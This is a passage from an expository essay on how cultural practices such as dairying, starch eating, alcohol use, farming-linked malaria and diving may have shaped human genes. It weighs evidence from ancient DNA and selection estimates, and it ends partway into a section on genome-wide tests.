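People tend to assume that culture changes faster than bodies do, but few have measured it. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates in living and fossil animals. Most of the artefacts were North American, and the measurements were simple, such as pot thickness, stone point width and house length. Perreault expressed both sets of rates in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years. The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187.

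These averages are hard to interpret because measured rates fall as the interval between measurements gets longer. A population may change in one direction and then back, so the net change over a thousand years is much less than the sum of the yearly changes. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the lines at the same interval. At one year, artefacts changed 1.5 times as fast as animals. At 1,000 years, they changed 5.7 times as fast, with a typical artefact's dimensions changing by about 42 per cent and a typical animal's by about 6 per cent.

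Measurement error probably explains much of the fall in rates over longer intervals. If archaeologists misjudge the average thickness of a set of pots by 1 per cent, that adds about 10,000 darwins to a rate measured over one year but only 10 to a rate measured over 1,000. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested this on biological data by shuffling the amounts of change among the time intervals. For 5,886 rates of change in body size, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in those data, and the same model fitted to shuffled data still explained an average of 85.6 per cent of it. They did not study artefacts, but the same arithmetic applies, so Perreault's one-year ratio may largely compare two kinds of error, and the 1,000-year ratio is more trustworthy.

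Neither ratio accounts for generation time, and many of the animals breed much faster than people. When Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, leaving out fossils and assuming 20 years for a human generation, the gap widened. The fitted coefficients imply that, over 1,000 years, artefacts changed roughly 40 times as fast per generation as animals. This may be an underestimate. Perreault used only sequences that looked continuous, which may have excluded some rapid changes in tradition because archaeologists often can't tell them from the arrival of new people. The method also misses changes such as the replacement of arrows by guns, though it captures changes in the size of an arrowhead.

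In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues compared modern products with living animals and found that the two changed at about the same speed. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their data on 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 medical articles. The researchers tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels over about half a century each, and compared them with Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. Biologists had chosen to study these animals because they hoped to see evolution happen. According to ZME Science, about a quarter of the cultural traits kept returning to an average, as when loud guitars go out of fashion and come back.

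The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the animals have generations of about a year, and that the comparison should be with a species that breeds as slowly as people. Leroi replies that a year is also a fair generation time for a pop song, but agrees that even the slowest-changing products change faster than human biology. If human bodies changed as much per generation as the animals did, songs would change nearly 30 times as fast as people, which is close to Perreault's figure. Both figures are far below the factor of 100,000 that appears in the debate about AI. But Lambert, Leroi and colleagues had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expects to change very quickly.

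How long a particular practice lasts matters more for selection on genes than how fast culture changes on average. Perreault notes that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, or 25 generations. Foragers in northern Asia used tiny stone blades called microliths for at least 3,000 years, or more than 100 generations. If a tradition as long as the microlith one gave an allele a 5 per cent advantage, the allele could rise from 1 per cent to more than half the population, even if much else changed in that time.

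### Three periods of human history

The time genes had to respond differs enormously between periods. The first period runs from the oldest known stone tools, 3.3 million years ago, to the start of farming. The second runs from then to the beginnings of industry around 1750. Some people were farming by about 11,000 BC, but most took it up later, so 400 generations is a reasonable round number for the second period. The last column shows the advantage an allele would need to rise from a frequency of 1 per cent to 99 per cent within each period.

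| Period | Generations | Allele at 1% with *s* = 1% reaches | Allele at 1% with *s* = 5% reaches | *s* needed for 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone tools to farming | about 117,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.008% |
| Farming to industry | about 400 | 36% | nearly 100% | 2.3% |
| Industry to now | about 10 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 150% |

Before farming, time hardly limited how well genes could follow cultural change. In a population of 10,000, drift would overwhelm an advantage as small as 0.008 per cent about half the time, so drift set the lower limit on the advantages selection could favour. New mutations were also scarce. A given DNA letter would have mutated about 30 times in the whole period, and if the change gave a 1 per cent advantage, the chance that it ever became established was somewhat less than half. Traits that depend on many genes were not limited in this way, and slow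 cultural change gave them time to respond. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a record of stone tools in which long stretches of little change separate sudden shifts. Genes, including those that affected the hand, the brain or the ability to learn, could have adapted to almost any practice that lasted through one of those stretches.

Between the start of farming and industrialisation, only strongly favoured alleles had time for a full sweep. Those with an advantage of about 1 per cent could become common, and weaker ones could barely begin to spread. Traits influenced by many genes could still change a great deal. With heritability of 0.5, parents need to differ from their generation's average by only 0.005 of a standard deviation, or a third of a millimetre in height, for the average to move one standard deviation in 400 generations. But selection had to continue in the same direction.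 A habit that people dropped after three centuries would have had little lasting effect on traits shaped by either one gene or many.

No sweep has been possible since 1750 under ordinary selection, because carriers would have had to leave two and a half times as many surviving children as everyone else in every generation. Culture has meanwhile changed very quickly. *Evolution and sustainability* notes that in less than a century the human population grew fourfold and economic output sixfold. New mutations are now plentiful, since among seven billion people every DNA letter mutates about 175 times per generation, but none has had time to spread far. Alleles that were already common could have become slightly more common, rising for example from 50 to 62 per cent with a steady 5 per cent advantage. Average height could have shifted by nearly 2 cm under the selection in the earlier example,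 but this would be hard to detect because better food and medicine have changed height by much more.

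## Milk drinking and lactase persistence

The body cannot absorb lactose, the main sugar in milk, until an enzyme called lactase splits it into two smaller sugars in the small intestine. Human babies produce lactase, but in most people, as in other mammals, production falls after weaning. Lactose that an adult cannot split moves on to the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing cramps, bloating and diarrhoea. Some people keep producing lactase all their lives, a trait called lactase persistence. Roughly a third of present-day populations have it, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*.

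In Europeans, the trait comes mainly from a change to a single letter of DNA, a T where other people have a C. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* places it about 14,000 letters before the lactase gene, inside a neighbouring gene. The allele, written −13,910∗T, lies in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls how active another gene is. The T keeps lactase production from shutting down without changing the enzyme itself.

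### Separate mutations with the same effect

Many Africans can also digest milk as adults, but usually because of different mutations. In *Convergent adaptation of human lactase persistence in Africa and Europe*, Tishkoff, Reed and colleagues (2007) tested 470 people in Tanzania, Kenya and Sudan and found three more variants associated with persistence, all close to the European one. In laboratory tests, each made the lactase gene more active. The DNA around each variant was different, so each had arisen separately.

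Chromosomes with one lactase persistence variant, −14,010∗C, matched one another over more than two million DNA letters. Paired chromosomes swap segments every generation, which shortens such matches over time, so a match this long suggests that the variant spread quickly, within about the last 7,000 years. Liebert, López and colleagues (2017), in *World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles and the complex effects of recombination*, count at least five independent lactase persistence variants across Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

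These separate origins are the best evidence that dairying caused lactase persistence to spread. Drift, migration or selection on a neighbouring gene could make a single allele common, but they are unlikely to have done so for different mutations with the same effect on lactase in several populations that kept animals for milk. Persistence is also close to absent in the Americas, Oceania and much of East Asia, where people traditionally had no animals to milk (Segurel, Guarino-Vignon and colleagues, 2020, *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*). Within Sudan and South Sudan, persistence alleles are more common among herding peoples than among others (Hollfelder, Babiker and colleagues, 2021, *The Genetic Variation of Lactase Persistence Alleles in Sudan and South Sudan*).

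The match between milk drinking and lactase persistence is not perfect. Penn Today reports that nearly half of the Hadza, a foraging people of Tanzania, are persistent, though they carry none of the known variants. In Europe, selection may also have acted on something besides lactase. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the favoured variants near the lactase gene began to spread before the persistence allele did. Some neighbouring genes influence immunity, and selection on them could account for part of the rise in persistence in Europe. It would not easily explain why the African mutations also increase lactase production.

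### Milk came first

People were milking animals thousands of years before many adults could digest lactose. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2022) combined evidence from pots, bones and ancient DNA. The ages at which herders slaughtered sheep and goats suggest that dairying began in southwest Asia in the ninth millennium BC, and pots from northwest Anatolia contain milk fat from the seventh millennium BC. The first farmers to enter Europe brought dairying with them, although few if any were lactase persistent. The earliest person in the data to carry the lactase persistence allele lived around 4700 BC, and the allele became common only after about 2000 BC.

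The date of the first carrier is less certain than the date of the rise. The persistence allele has a T where the other allele has a C, and decay often makes a C in ancient DNA look like a T. Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026), in *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, re-examined a person from what is now Ukraine, dated to about 4000 BC, whom earlier studies had counted as a carrier. They found the T in only one fragment of DNA and could not rule out an error. The oldest carrier they confirmed lived in what is now the Czech Republic between 3000 and 2000 BC. The evidence for the later rise comes from many more people. In Segurel and colleagues' data, the allele's frequency in Europe was 1.2 per cent between 5,000 and 4,000 years ago and averaged 31 per cent over the last 3,000 years.

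Selection takes a long time to make a rare allele common, so the long delay does not rule out milk as the cause. Evershed and colleagues estimate an *s* of 1.1 to 1.7 per cent across Europe and nearby parts of Asia. At that strength, the sweep formula gives 15,000 to 23,000 years for a rise from 1 to 99 per cent. An allele at 1 per cent in 7000 BC would have reached only 7 to 17 per cent by 2000 BC and 26 to 70 per cent today. Actual frequencies now range from 26 per cent in Mediterranean Europe to 75 per cent in the British Isles, where selection may have been stronger than average.

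### Whether more milk meant stronger selection

If the benefit came simply from drinking milk, the allele should have risen fastest where and when people used the most milk. Evershed and colleagues tested this with 6,899 animal fat residues from pots at 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. Chemists can distinguish milk fat from body fat because one of the fatty acids in milk contains less carbon-13 than the same acid in body fat. Milk use was widespread from the start of farming, but it was higher in western France, northern Europe and the British Isles than in central Europe, and apparently absent from Neolithic sites in Greece.

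The researchers then turned to the DNA of about 1,800 ancient people and let the strength of selection vary over time:

*s*(*t*) = *b* × *m*(*t*)<sup>1/*a* − 1</sup>

Here *m* is the level of the suspected cause on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of fat residues that came from milk, and *b* is the maximum strength of selection. The number *a* sets how closely selection follows *m*. Selection is constant when *a* is 1 and proportional to *m* when *a* is 0.5. For each suspected cause, the researchers found the values that made the observed alleles most probable and compared the result with constant selection.

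A model in which selection varied with milk use explained the allele data no better than one with constant selection. Letting selection vary with settlement density made the data 284 times more probable than under constant selection, and letting it vary with population fluctuations made them 689 times more probable. An extra adjustable number usually improves a model's fit slightly, but an irrelevant variable should make the data more than about seven times more probable only once in twenty tries. Gains as large as these are unlikely to be due to luck, even allowing for the nine tests that were run.

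The negative result for milk is weaker. The comparison used only 1,293 people from four regions, with about 30 copies of the persistence allele among them. When Evershed and colleagues simulated data in which milk use drove selection, their method detected the effect in 81 per cent of simulations with at least as many copies of the allele as the real data, but in only 51 per cent of all simulations.

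Residues in pots are also poor evidence of who drank fresh milk. Cheese and yoghurt keep their fat after losing much of their lactose, so a residue doesn't show how much lactose anyone consumed. In the two-variable model, *c* would be the share of people who drank milk with the lactose still in it, which may have been only weakly related to the share of pots with milk fat. The result counts against the idea that more dairying of any kind meant stronger selection, but drinking fresh milk could still have caused the selection.

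### Famine and disease

To find out how much harm milk does to people without lactase persistence, Evershed and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. About 92 per cent of those without the persistence allele mainly used fresh cow's milk, compared with 93 per cent of carriers. Carriers did not live longer or have more children. They also did not have more vitamin D or denser bones, although both would be expected if milk had made up for weak northern sunlight, a long-standing explanation for the allele's spread. The survey asked which kind of milk people mainly used, so it counted even those who only added a little to tea, but milk evidently does little harm to most well-fed adults in a modern country.

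The researchers therefore propose that drinking milk was dangerous for non-persistent people only in bad conditions. Under their crisis mechanism, people who ran out of other food during a famine would have drunk more fresh milk, and diarrhoea that is only unpleasant for a healthy adult can kill someone who is severely malnourished. Under their chronic mechanism, crowded settlements and close contact with animals spread infections, which were deadlier for people who lost fluid after drinking milk. Deaths in later childhood may have contributed most to selection, since non-persistent children would already have been losing the ability to digest lactose.

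Both mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Evershed and colleagues used a database of more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates. They measured settlement density by how close together the sites of a given period were, and population change by whether there were more or fewer dates than the long-term trend predicted. Neither is a count of famines or infections. Their description implies that the population measure was highest when numbers were well above the trend, not after a collapse. This does not fit a famine theory well, unless the most crowded regions were also the ones that ran short of food.

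Weak sunlight also explained the allele data better than constant selection did, even though carriers in UK Biobank did not have higher vitamin D levels. The researchers warn that sunlight follows latitude, so it might reflect where the allele originated or where migrants took it. Settlement density and population might also reflect migration, because the model leaves it out and herders from the steppe may have carried the allele across Europe during the period it covers. Greater use of wild animals made the allele data 34 times more probable than constant selection did. That use could reflect failed harvests or exposure to new diseases, but the result could also be evidence against the chronic mechanism if most infections came from livestock.

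Segurel and colleagues had already questioned the famine explanation because food shortages also affect animals, and starving herds give no milk. The archaeologist Shevan Wilkin, in Scientific American's *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, doubts that hardship fully explains why persistence was missing or very rare in early dairying populations, which must also have faced famine and infection. The slow spread of rare alleles partly answers this objection, but it does not explain why the allele is still rare in some populations that have had it for thousands of years.

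Nutrition might also have mattered more in the past than it does in modern Britain. In *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, Stock and Wells (2023) link milk's extra calories and protein to greater growth in past and present populations. Carriers in UK Biobank are no taller than non-carriers, but that is a weak test because nearly everyone in the study uses milk.

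### Dairying without persistence

Central Asian herders depend heavily on dairy products, yet few of them are lactase persistent. Mongolians get about 35 per cent of their energy from dairy in summer. Segurel and colleagues genotyped 963 people from 30 Central Asian populations and estimated that 12 per cent of herders were persistent, compared with 18 per cent of farmers. The persistence allele has been in the region for at least 3,700 years, so the lack of a mutation does not explain why so few herders are persistent. Segurel and colleagues calculate that a selection coefficient (*s*) of 4 per cent would have raised the allele's frequency from 5 per cent to 51 per cent in 3,000 years, but it has stayed at around 5 per cent.

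The most likely reason is that these herders let bacteria digest the lactose. Traditionally, they don't drink raw milk but heat it and add a little to tea, or turn it into yoghurt, curd or fermented drinks such as *kumis*. Mare's milk has 6.6 grams of lactose per 100 grams, more than the 4.7 in cow's milk, but fermentation reduces this to between 0.2 and 4 grams. The bacteria also survive in the gut and keep breaking down lactose there. Yoghurt and kefir cause 60 to 80 per cent fewer symptoms than unfermented milk. People without lactase persistence still can't get glucose from the remaining lactose, but they get the fat, protein and calcium.

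Armenians have a similar history. Antonosyan and colleagues found milk proteins in the hardened dental plaque of 16 people from nine sites, the oldest from the Middle Bronze Age, and other finds date dairying in the wider region to at least the fourth millennium BC. Yet the persistence allele has a frequency of only 6 to 8 per cent in modern Armenians, which Antonosyan and colleagues tentatively attribute to fermented foods such as *matsun*, the local yoghurt.

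Fermentation alone doesn't explain why lactase persistence became common in Europeans but not in some other herding peoples, since Europeans were also making cheese about 7,000 years ago. Segurel and colleagues suggest that cattle herders in northern Europe and East Africa may have had more milk than people who kept mostly sheep, goats or horses, or may have used it differently. To test this, researchers would need to compare how much fresh milk different peoples drink, but there is very little data on this.

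South Asia is something close to a natural experiment, because people across the region eat dairy products but only some live mainly by herding. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2025) uses about 8,000 genomes, nearly all from living people. In most groups, the allele's frequency depends almost entirely on how much ancestry they have from the steppe herders who brought it to the region, so there is little sign that selection has changed its frequency since. The exceptions are the Gujjar of Pakistan and the Toda, the only two herding peoples in the data, in whom the allele is about as common as in northern Europeans.

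In simulations of both groups' histories, drift almost never produced such high frequencies. Both groups also have far more steppe DNA around the lactase gene than in the rest of the genome, as expected from selection on an imported allele. Their neighbours probably went through similar famines and epidemics, so hardship alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Drinking fresh milk is an obvious candidate explanation, though the Toda also make yoghurt, butter and cheese, and the study did not measure how much of each people consumed. If Evershed and colleagues are right about famine and disease, selection would have needed both hard conditions and a habit of drinking milk that still contained lactose.

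### Whether the allele changed dairying

Strong evidence that dairying changed allele frequencies supports the loop through step 3, but there is much less evidence for step 4, in which the allele then changed dairying. Evershed and colleagues did not find the virtuous circle usually described, in which persistent people drank more milk and heavier milk drinking then strengthened selection. Europeans used milk widely when almost none of them were persistent. In the British Isles, the share of fat residues that came from milk gradually declined over 7,000 years, while the allele eventually became more common there than in any other region studied.

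People today don't need the allele to start consuming milk either. In UK Biobank, carriers are barely more likely than others to consume milk, so *c*₁ and *c*₀ are almost equal. Milk consumption in China, where very few people are lactase persistent, has risen more than 25-fold in five decades. The allele may have had a larger effect when milk was a bigger part of the diet, perhaps by encouraging people to drink it fresh instead of fermenting it. Fat residues in pots would not show that change, because fresh and fermented milk leave much the same fat.

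## Starch, fats, alcohol, malaria and diving: how strong the other cases are

Lactase persistence is the best-documented case of a practice changing human genes, but researchers have proposed many others. A convincing case has to pass four tests:

1. **Function.** The allele does something that would plausibly help people who live with the practice.
2. **Selection.** Its frequency changed more than drift and migration can explain.
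3. **Timing.** The change came after the practice began.
4. **Link to the practice.** The allele is more common, or rose faster, among people who follow the practice than among people of similar ancestry in similar places who don't.

The fourth test is usually the hardest. Farmers took their alleles with them when they moved, so an allele can be common in farming peoples even if farming never favoured it.

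The timing test concerns when selection began, not when the mutation arose, and both dates are uncertain. *Systematic underestimation of the age of selected alleles* (Kelley, 2012) reports simulations in which standard dating methods tended to make selected alleles look too young. An estimated age under 10,000 years is therefore weak evidence that an allele spread after farming began.

### Amylase and starch

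Amylase is the enzyme that breaks starch down into sugars. The gene *AMY1* codes for the amylase in saliva, and two related genes code for the amylase made in the pancreas. Most other great apes have two copies of *AMY1*, one from each parent, while people have between 2 and 20. *Diet and the evolution of human amylase gene copy number variation* (2007) reported that people with more copies have more amylase in their saliva, and that populations with starchy diets have more copies on average. The extra amylase probably improves digestion and might also help people survive intestinal disease.

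The extra copies are far older than farming, to which researchers first linked them. Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, traced all the modern versions of this stretch of DNA to one that already had three copies of *AMY1* about 279,000 years ago. Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation*, put the first duplication at perhaps 800,000 years ago, partly because they found extra copies in some Neanderthals. Bolognini and colleagues found none in the three Neanderthals they examined. A forager who lived in Siberia 45,000 years ago had six copies, so farming didn't create the extra ones, but it could have made them more common.

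Bolognini and colleagues looked for selection on the amylase gene *AMY1* in DNA from 533 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 12,000 years. The average number of copies rose by about 2.9 in that time. In the 288 people with the clearest data, the frequency of versions with extra amylase genes rose from 12 to 86 per cent. The estimated selection coefficient, *s*, was about 2 per cent, and no simulation without selection produced such a large rise. The log-odds formula gives only 0.9 per cent for each copy of a favoured version, so the published figure probably compares people who have two copies with people who have none.

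The main doubt is whether migration, rather than selection, explains the higher copy numbers. Farmers from Anatolia replaced many of Europe's foragers and may have brought versions with more copies. The simulations included this mixing and dated the start of selection to about 9,000 years ago. Another method in the study dated the strongest selection to between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago, before farming reached most of Europe about 8,500 years ago. Yilmaz and colleagues, who had fewer ancient genomes, found that copy numbers rose among European farmers over the past 4,000 years but did not differ significantly between farmers and foragers during the millennia when both lived in Europe.

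Several kinds of evidence support the link to diet. Among 382 living people from 33 populations, Bolognini and colleagues found more *AMY1* copies in farming peoples than in those who traditionally fished, hunted or herded. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals* reports that a deletion of one of the pancreatic amylase genes reaches a frequency of 52 per cent in northeast Siberians, whose diet has little starch. Ancestry could also explain these differences between human groups, but that objection doesn't apply to other species. Dogs, pigs, rats and mice, which have long eaten people's food, gained extra amylase genes independently. *Independent amylase gene copy number bursts correlate with dietary preferences in mammals* found that, across mammals, copy number rises with the amount of starch in the diet.

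Yilmaz and colleagues also suggest that extra copies may have made wild grains more appealing or easier to tolerate, and so encouraged people to start farming them. That would be step 4 of the loop, but so far it is only a hypothesis.

### FADS genes and fats

People need long-chain polyunsaturated fatty acids. Meat and fish contain them, while plants mostly provide shorter ones, which the body converts into long-chain ones with the help of enzymes encoded by the genes *FADS1* and *FADS2*. Alleles that speed up this conversion should help people who eat mostly plants.

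There is good evidence that selection favoured the faster version. According to *The role of Beringia in human adaptation to Arctic conditions*, its frequency in Europe has risen from less than 10 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in 10,000 years. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) analysed 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions and estimated a fairly steady *s* of about 1 per cent in Europe. Selection also favoured this version in East Asia and grew stronger there over the past 100 generations.

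Farming explains the timing less well. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* reports that selection on these genes began earlier than previously thought. *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa* concludes that the faster alleles arose before people left Africa, which it dates to about 85,000 years ago, and that they became universal in African populations. If they spread there so early, something other than farming must have favoured them.

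Researchers can also easily mistake selection in one population for selection in another. Several studies reported selection on these genes in Native Americans, which researchers attributed to conditions in Beringia, the land that once joined Siberia to Alaska. The studies used a test that looks for one population that has diverged from two others. But Mathieson (2020), in *Limited Evidence for Selection at the FADS Locus in Native American Populations*, showed that selection had changed the European comparison group, and possibly the East Asian one. Native Americans had probably just kept a version that was already common in northern Eurasia when their ancestors left.

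South Asia may provide an independent case. *Interpreting Clinical Trials With Omega-3 Supplements in the Context of Ancestry* describes selection there on a different *FADS2* mutation that also speeds up the conversion and may be an adaptation to a more vegetarian diet. Separate mutations with the same effect were the best evidence in the milk case, but FADS alleles are harder to interpret. They also affect blood fats and several kinds of blood cell, so they may have spread for reasons other than diet.

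### ADH1B and alcohol

The liver converts alcohol into acetaldehyde, a toxic substance that makes some people flush and feel ill. One allele of the gene *ADH1B* produces an enzyme that does this up to 100 times faster. Carriers have a lower risk of alcoholism, probably because drinking is unpleasant for them. The drug disulfiram, which doctors prescribe to prevent relapse, also makes drinking unpleasant.

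Peng, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, tested 2,275 people from 38 populations. The frequency of the 47His allele was 98.5 per cent among Han Chinese in Zhejiang, near some of the oldest rice-farming sites, but averaged 14 per cent among Tibetans. Across 14 regions of China, the correlation between the allele's frequency and the age of rice farming was 0.77. People in China were fermenting rice by about 9,000 years ago, so alcohol is a plausible link between the two. But neighbouring regions share ancestors, and any allele that spread from the southeast could show a similar pattern.

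The dates conflict badly. Peng and colleagues estimated the allele's age at 7,300 to 9,900 years from the DNA on one side of it, and at 115,000 to 209,000 years from the DNA on the other. They preferred the younger estimate because chromosomes rarely swap segments on the side that gave the older one, which makes the method unreliable there. *Exploring the genetic diversity of the Japanese population* cites evidence that selection began before Japan's Jomon period, and therefore long before rice farming reached Japan. Colbran and colleagues found that selection in East Asia strengthened between 150 and 100 generations ago, thousands of years after rice farming began.

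The best evidence of a link to farming comes from Ethiopia. In *Signatures of Convergent Evolution and Natural Selection at the Alcohol Dehydrogenase Gene*, McQuillan, Ranciaro and colleagues (2022) scanned the genomes of 1,071 people from across Africa. In a group of Ethiopian farming peoples, the *ADH1B* allele had a frequency of 33 per cent and showed signs of recent selection. It had arrived from western Eurasia within about the last 2,000 years. Nearby foragers and herders with similar ancestry showed no signs of this selection, so ancestry and region alone are unlikely to explain the difference. However, McQuillan and colleagues found an even stronger signal in a nearby gene involved in fat metabolism, and selection on that gene may have made the *ADH1B* allele more common too.

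It is also unclear why the allele would help people have more surviving children. According to *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations*, resistance to alcoholism is unlikely to be the reason by itself. Another hypothesis is that acetaldehyde in the blood protects against parasites, which may have been a greater danger in rice-farming areas. Selection seems to have been fairly strong whatever the reason, since Akbari and colleagues estimate an *s* of 2.3 per cent in western Eurasia.

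If carriers did benefit from drinking less, then drinking favoured an allele that discourages drinking. In the two-variable model, heavy drinking would be less common among carriers than non-carriers (*c*₁ < *c*₀), so the allele's spread would tend to reduce heavy drinking. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of an allele changing behaviour, though a lower risk of alcoholism in individuals doesn't prove that whole societies drank less.

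### Sickle-cell and malaria

One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. In 1958 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone proposed that West African farmers had helped the allele spread by clearing forest, which gave mosquitoes places to breed. The allele's protective effect is much better established than farming's role in its spread. *Resistance to malaria in humans* gives a selection coefficient (*s*) of 15.2 per cent, many times the estimates for lactase persistence.

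Even so, the allele cannot become universal, because more children inherit two copies as it becomes more common. Suppose that people with one copy leave 1 + *s* surviving children for every one left by people with none, and that people with two copies leave none. The allele then stops rising at a frequency of

*p* = *s* / (1 + 2*s*)

which is about 12 per cent when *s* is 0.152. More malaria increases *s* and so raises this limit. If malaria disappears, the allele starts to decline.

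*Resistance to malaria in humans* estimates the mutation's age at 1,440 years, and studies cited by *Genetic comparison of sickle cell anaemia cohorts* estimate 7,300 and 22,000 years. The oldest date is well before farming, but Livingstone could still be right if the allele stayed rare until farming increased malaria. *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation* argues that the mutation arose only once. Some researchers used to think it had arisen several times, 4,000 to 5,000 years ago, as people took up agriculture, so a single origin removes that support for the farming hypothesis.

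Other mutations that protect against malaria did arise separately. One that is common in Southeast Asia is estimated to be about 2,500 years old, and *Malaria was a weak selective force in ancient Europeans* notes that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* may have spread widely beyond Africa only in the last 6,000 years. These mutations are strong evidence that malaria caused selection, but malaria depends on temperature, rainfall and the local mosquitoes as well as on farming. Comparing farmers with neighbouring foragers would not fully separate the effect of farming from these other causes, because mosquitoes from a farmer's clearing bite foragers too.

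### Spleens and diving

The Bajau of Southeast Asia have traditionally lived on houseboats and dived for much of their food, sometimes to more than 70 metres with only weights and wooden goggles. When a person dives, the spleen contracts and releases stored red blood cells, which raises the blood's oxygen content by 2.8 to 9.6 per cent. A larger spleen might therefore allow longer dives.

Ilardo, Moltke and colleagues (2018), in *Physiological and Genetic Adaptations to Diving in Sea Nomads*, used ultrasound to compare the spleens of 43 Bajau with those of 33 Saluan, who live about 25 kilometres away and have little to do with the sea. The Bajau had larger spleens, and spleen size did not differ significantly between Bajau who dived and those who didn't. After adjustment for age, sex, height, weight and diving, the difference in spleen size between the two peoples was only just statistically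 significant (*p* = 0.044).

The researchers then looked for alleles that were unusually common in the Bajau. Of the 25 strongest candidates, only one, in the gene *PDE10A*, was significantly associated with spleen size. A closely linked variant has a frequency of 37 per cent in the Bajau and 7 per cent in the Saluan. In Europeans, the same variants are associated with higher levels of thyroid hormone. *Genetic and training adaptations in the Haenyeo divers of Jeju, Korea* cites an experiment in which mice had more red blood cells after researchers blocked the gene with a drug. The allele therefore has a plausible function, though the Bajau study did not test whether carriers dive for longer or have more children.

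The timing is a serious problem. Ilardo and colleagues estimated that selection started about 15,400 years ago, with an *s* of 0.5 per cent, but the history of houseboat life they cite goes back only a little over 1,000 years. The Bajau may have been diving long before they lived on houseboats. If selection began only 1,000 years ago, the allele would have needed an advantage of about 6 per cent to rise from its frequency in the Saluan to its frequency in the Bajau.

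Training may also enlarge the spleen. *Apnoea as a novel method to improve exercise performance* describes studies in which the spleen grew after eight weeks of breath-hold training, and another in which six weeks made no difference. In *Spleen Size and Function in Sherpa Living High, Sherpa Living Low*, Sherpa at high altitude had larger spleens than Sherpa at low altitude, whose spleens were larger than those of other Nepalese lowlanders. Both genes and exposure to low oxygen probably matter.

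### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence supports a cultural cause. Sickle-cell would come first if the table ranked them only by the evidence that selection had occurred.

| Rank | Case | Function | Selection | Timing | Link to practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amylase and starch | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| 2 | *ADH1B* and alcohol | Fair | Good | Poor | Good |
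| 3 | Sickle-cell and farming | Very good | Very good | Poor | Fair |
| 4 | FADS and plant foods | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| 5 | Bajau spleens and diving | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |

The Bajau come last mainly because the case relies on measurements of only 76 people.

In the amylase, FADS and *ADH1B* cases, the proposed cause is a direct change in what people ate or drank. In the sickle-cell case, farmers changed their exposure to disease by accident. In the diving case, the proposed selection came from lack of oxygen.

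People can avoid a food that makes them ill or prepare it differently, which weakens selection on their genes. Central Asian herders, for example, ferment their milk. But West African farmers could not have known that their clearings were spreading malaria, so they had little reason to change how they farmed.

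## What ancient DNA shows about selection since farming

A handful of well-studied genes can show that farming changed human biology, but not how much of the genome it affected. Until recently, many scientists thought it affected very little. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times, they reasoned that a few hundred generations was too short for much evolution and that cultural evolution must have overwhelmed biological evolution by now. Their view is close to the claim that culture escaped natural selection because genes responded too slowly, which researchers can now test across the whole genome using ancient DNA.

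### The claim that evolution sped up

In 2007, Hawks and four colleagues argued in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* that selection had become much faster. Searching the DNA of living people of European, African and East Asian ancestry, they found hundreds of variants that had arisen within the last 40,000 years and quickly become common. Voight, Kudaravalli and colleagues (2006), in *A Map of Recent Positive Selection in the Human Genome*, had already found widespread signs of unfinished sweeps in all three groups, the strongest of them, by some measures, in the Yoruba of Nigeria.

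Hawks and his colleagues reasoned that if selection had always been this common, hundreds of new mutations would have become universal over 100,000 years, and each would have left a wide stretch of the genome with very little variation. Geneticists knew of very few such stretches, so the rate must have risen recently, by a factor of about ten. Farming and migration had exposed people to new foods, diseases and climates, while a more than hundredfold increase in population had supplied many more useful mutations.

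But completed sweeps may also be scarce because selection on an allele often stops or reverses, as Coop and colleagues suggested. If so, few sweeps would finish even if selection is no more common now than it used to be. They could also predict the most extreme differences in allele frequency between populations from the populations' average genetic divergence, which suggests that population history limited what local selection could do. In The Infinitesimal's *Where are the recent selective sweeps?*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that adaptations such as the Bajau's large spleens get so much attention because they are exceptionally rare.

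It is hard to tell from the DNA of living people whether an allele became common steadily or in bursts. With enough ancient DNA, researchers can follow its frequency through time.

### A test for steady trends

Akbari and colleagues assembled DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, including new data for 10,016 of them. They added DNA from 6,438 living people and tested 9.7 million variants.

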